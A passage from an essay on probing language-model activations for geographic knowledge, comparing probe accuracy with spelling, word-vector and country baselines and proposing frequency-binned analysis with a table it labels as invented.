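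These findings are more compatible than the dispute over world models suggests. Gurnee and Tegmark can conclude that the activations contain more than a separate label for each country. Garg can conclude that the world and United States scores exceed what his spelling baseline predicts. Barenholtz can conclude that a high R² does not require a map, though he says he is not claiming that language models lack one. None of these results shows whether the information beyond the name is richer for familiar places.

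### Baselines for each level of frequency

To find out, researchers would need to calculate the baselines separately for each group of places with similar frequency. No published study appears to have reported this. Garg's baseline requires only the names, coordinates and split, and Barenholtz has released his code, so researchers would mainly need to add a frequency estimate for each place.

The researcher would fit the probe and each baseline once on the same training places, then sort the held-out places into bins that each span a tenfold range of frequency. For each bin, the researcher would report the median error in kilometres for the probe, spelling, averaged word vectors, entity vectors and the country oracle, all scored on the same places. Places without a word vector or entity vector should form a separate group, since dropping them could remove much of the lowest-frequency bin.

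The following invented results show why the baselines matter.

| Mentions per place | Median error, spelling | Median error, probe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99 | 1,200 km | 900 km | 25% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 2,400 km | 900 km | 63% |

The probe is about as accurate for obscure places as for familiar ones, but the names of obscure places are much better predictors of location, perhaps because more of them include a state or province. The probe's predictions are more accurate than predictions from the name alone by 300 km for obscure places and 1,500 km for familiar ones, as we would expect if the model had learned more about the familiar places. If this difference disappeared among places whose names don't include a state or province, those labels would be a likelier explanation.

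Conversely, the probe's error could fall from 1,200 km in the rare bin to 600 km in the common bin while the spelling baseline's error falls from 2,400 km to 1,200 km. The probe's error would then be half the baseline's in both bins, so the common places may just have more informative names or lie in smaller countries. The country oracle would help identify the second explanation, because smaller countries would also lower its error in the common bin.

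A stricter version would compare familiar and obscure towns in the same country, using a probe trained after removing country information. The researcher could pair Villa Tresmares with a well-known Argentine town equally far from the country's average position, and give both names without a province. Knowing that both towns are in Argentina would not help the probe tell their positions apart. If the probe still located the well-known towns more accurately across many such pairs, and the spelling and word-vector baselines did not, that would be good evidence that the model encodes the positions of familiar places better.
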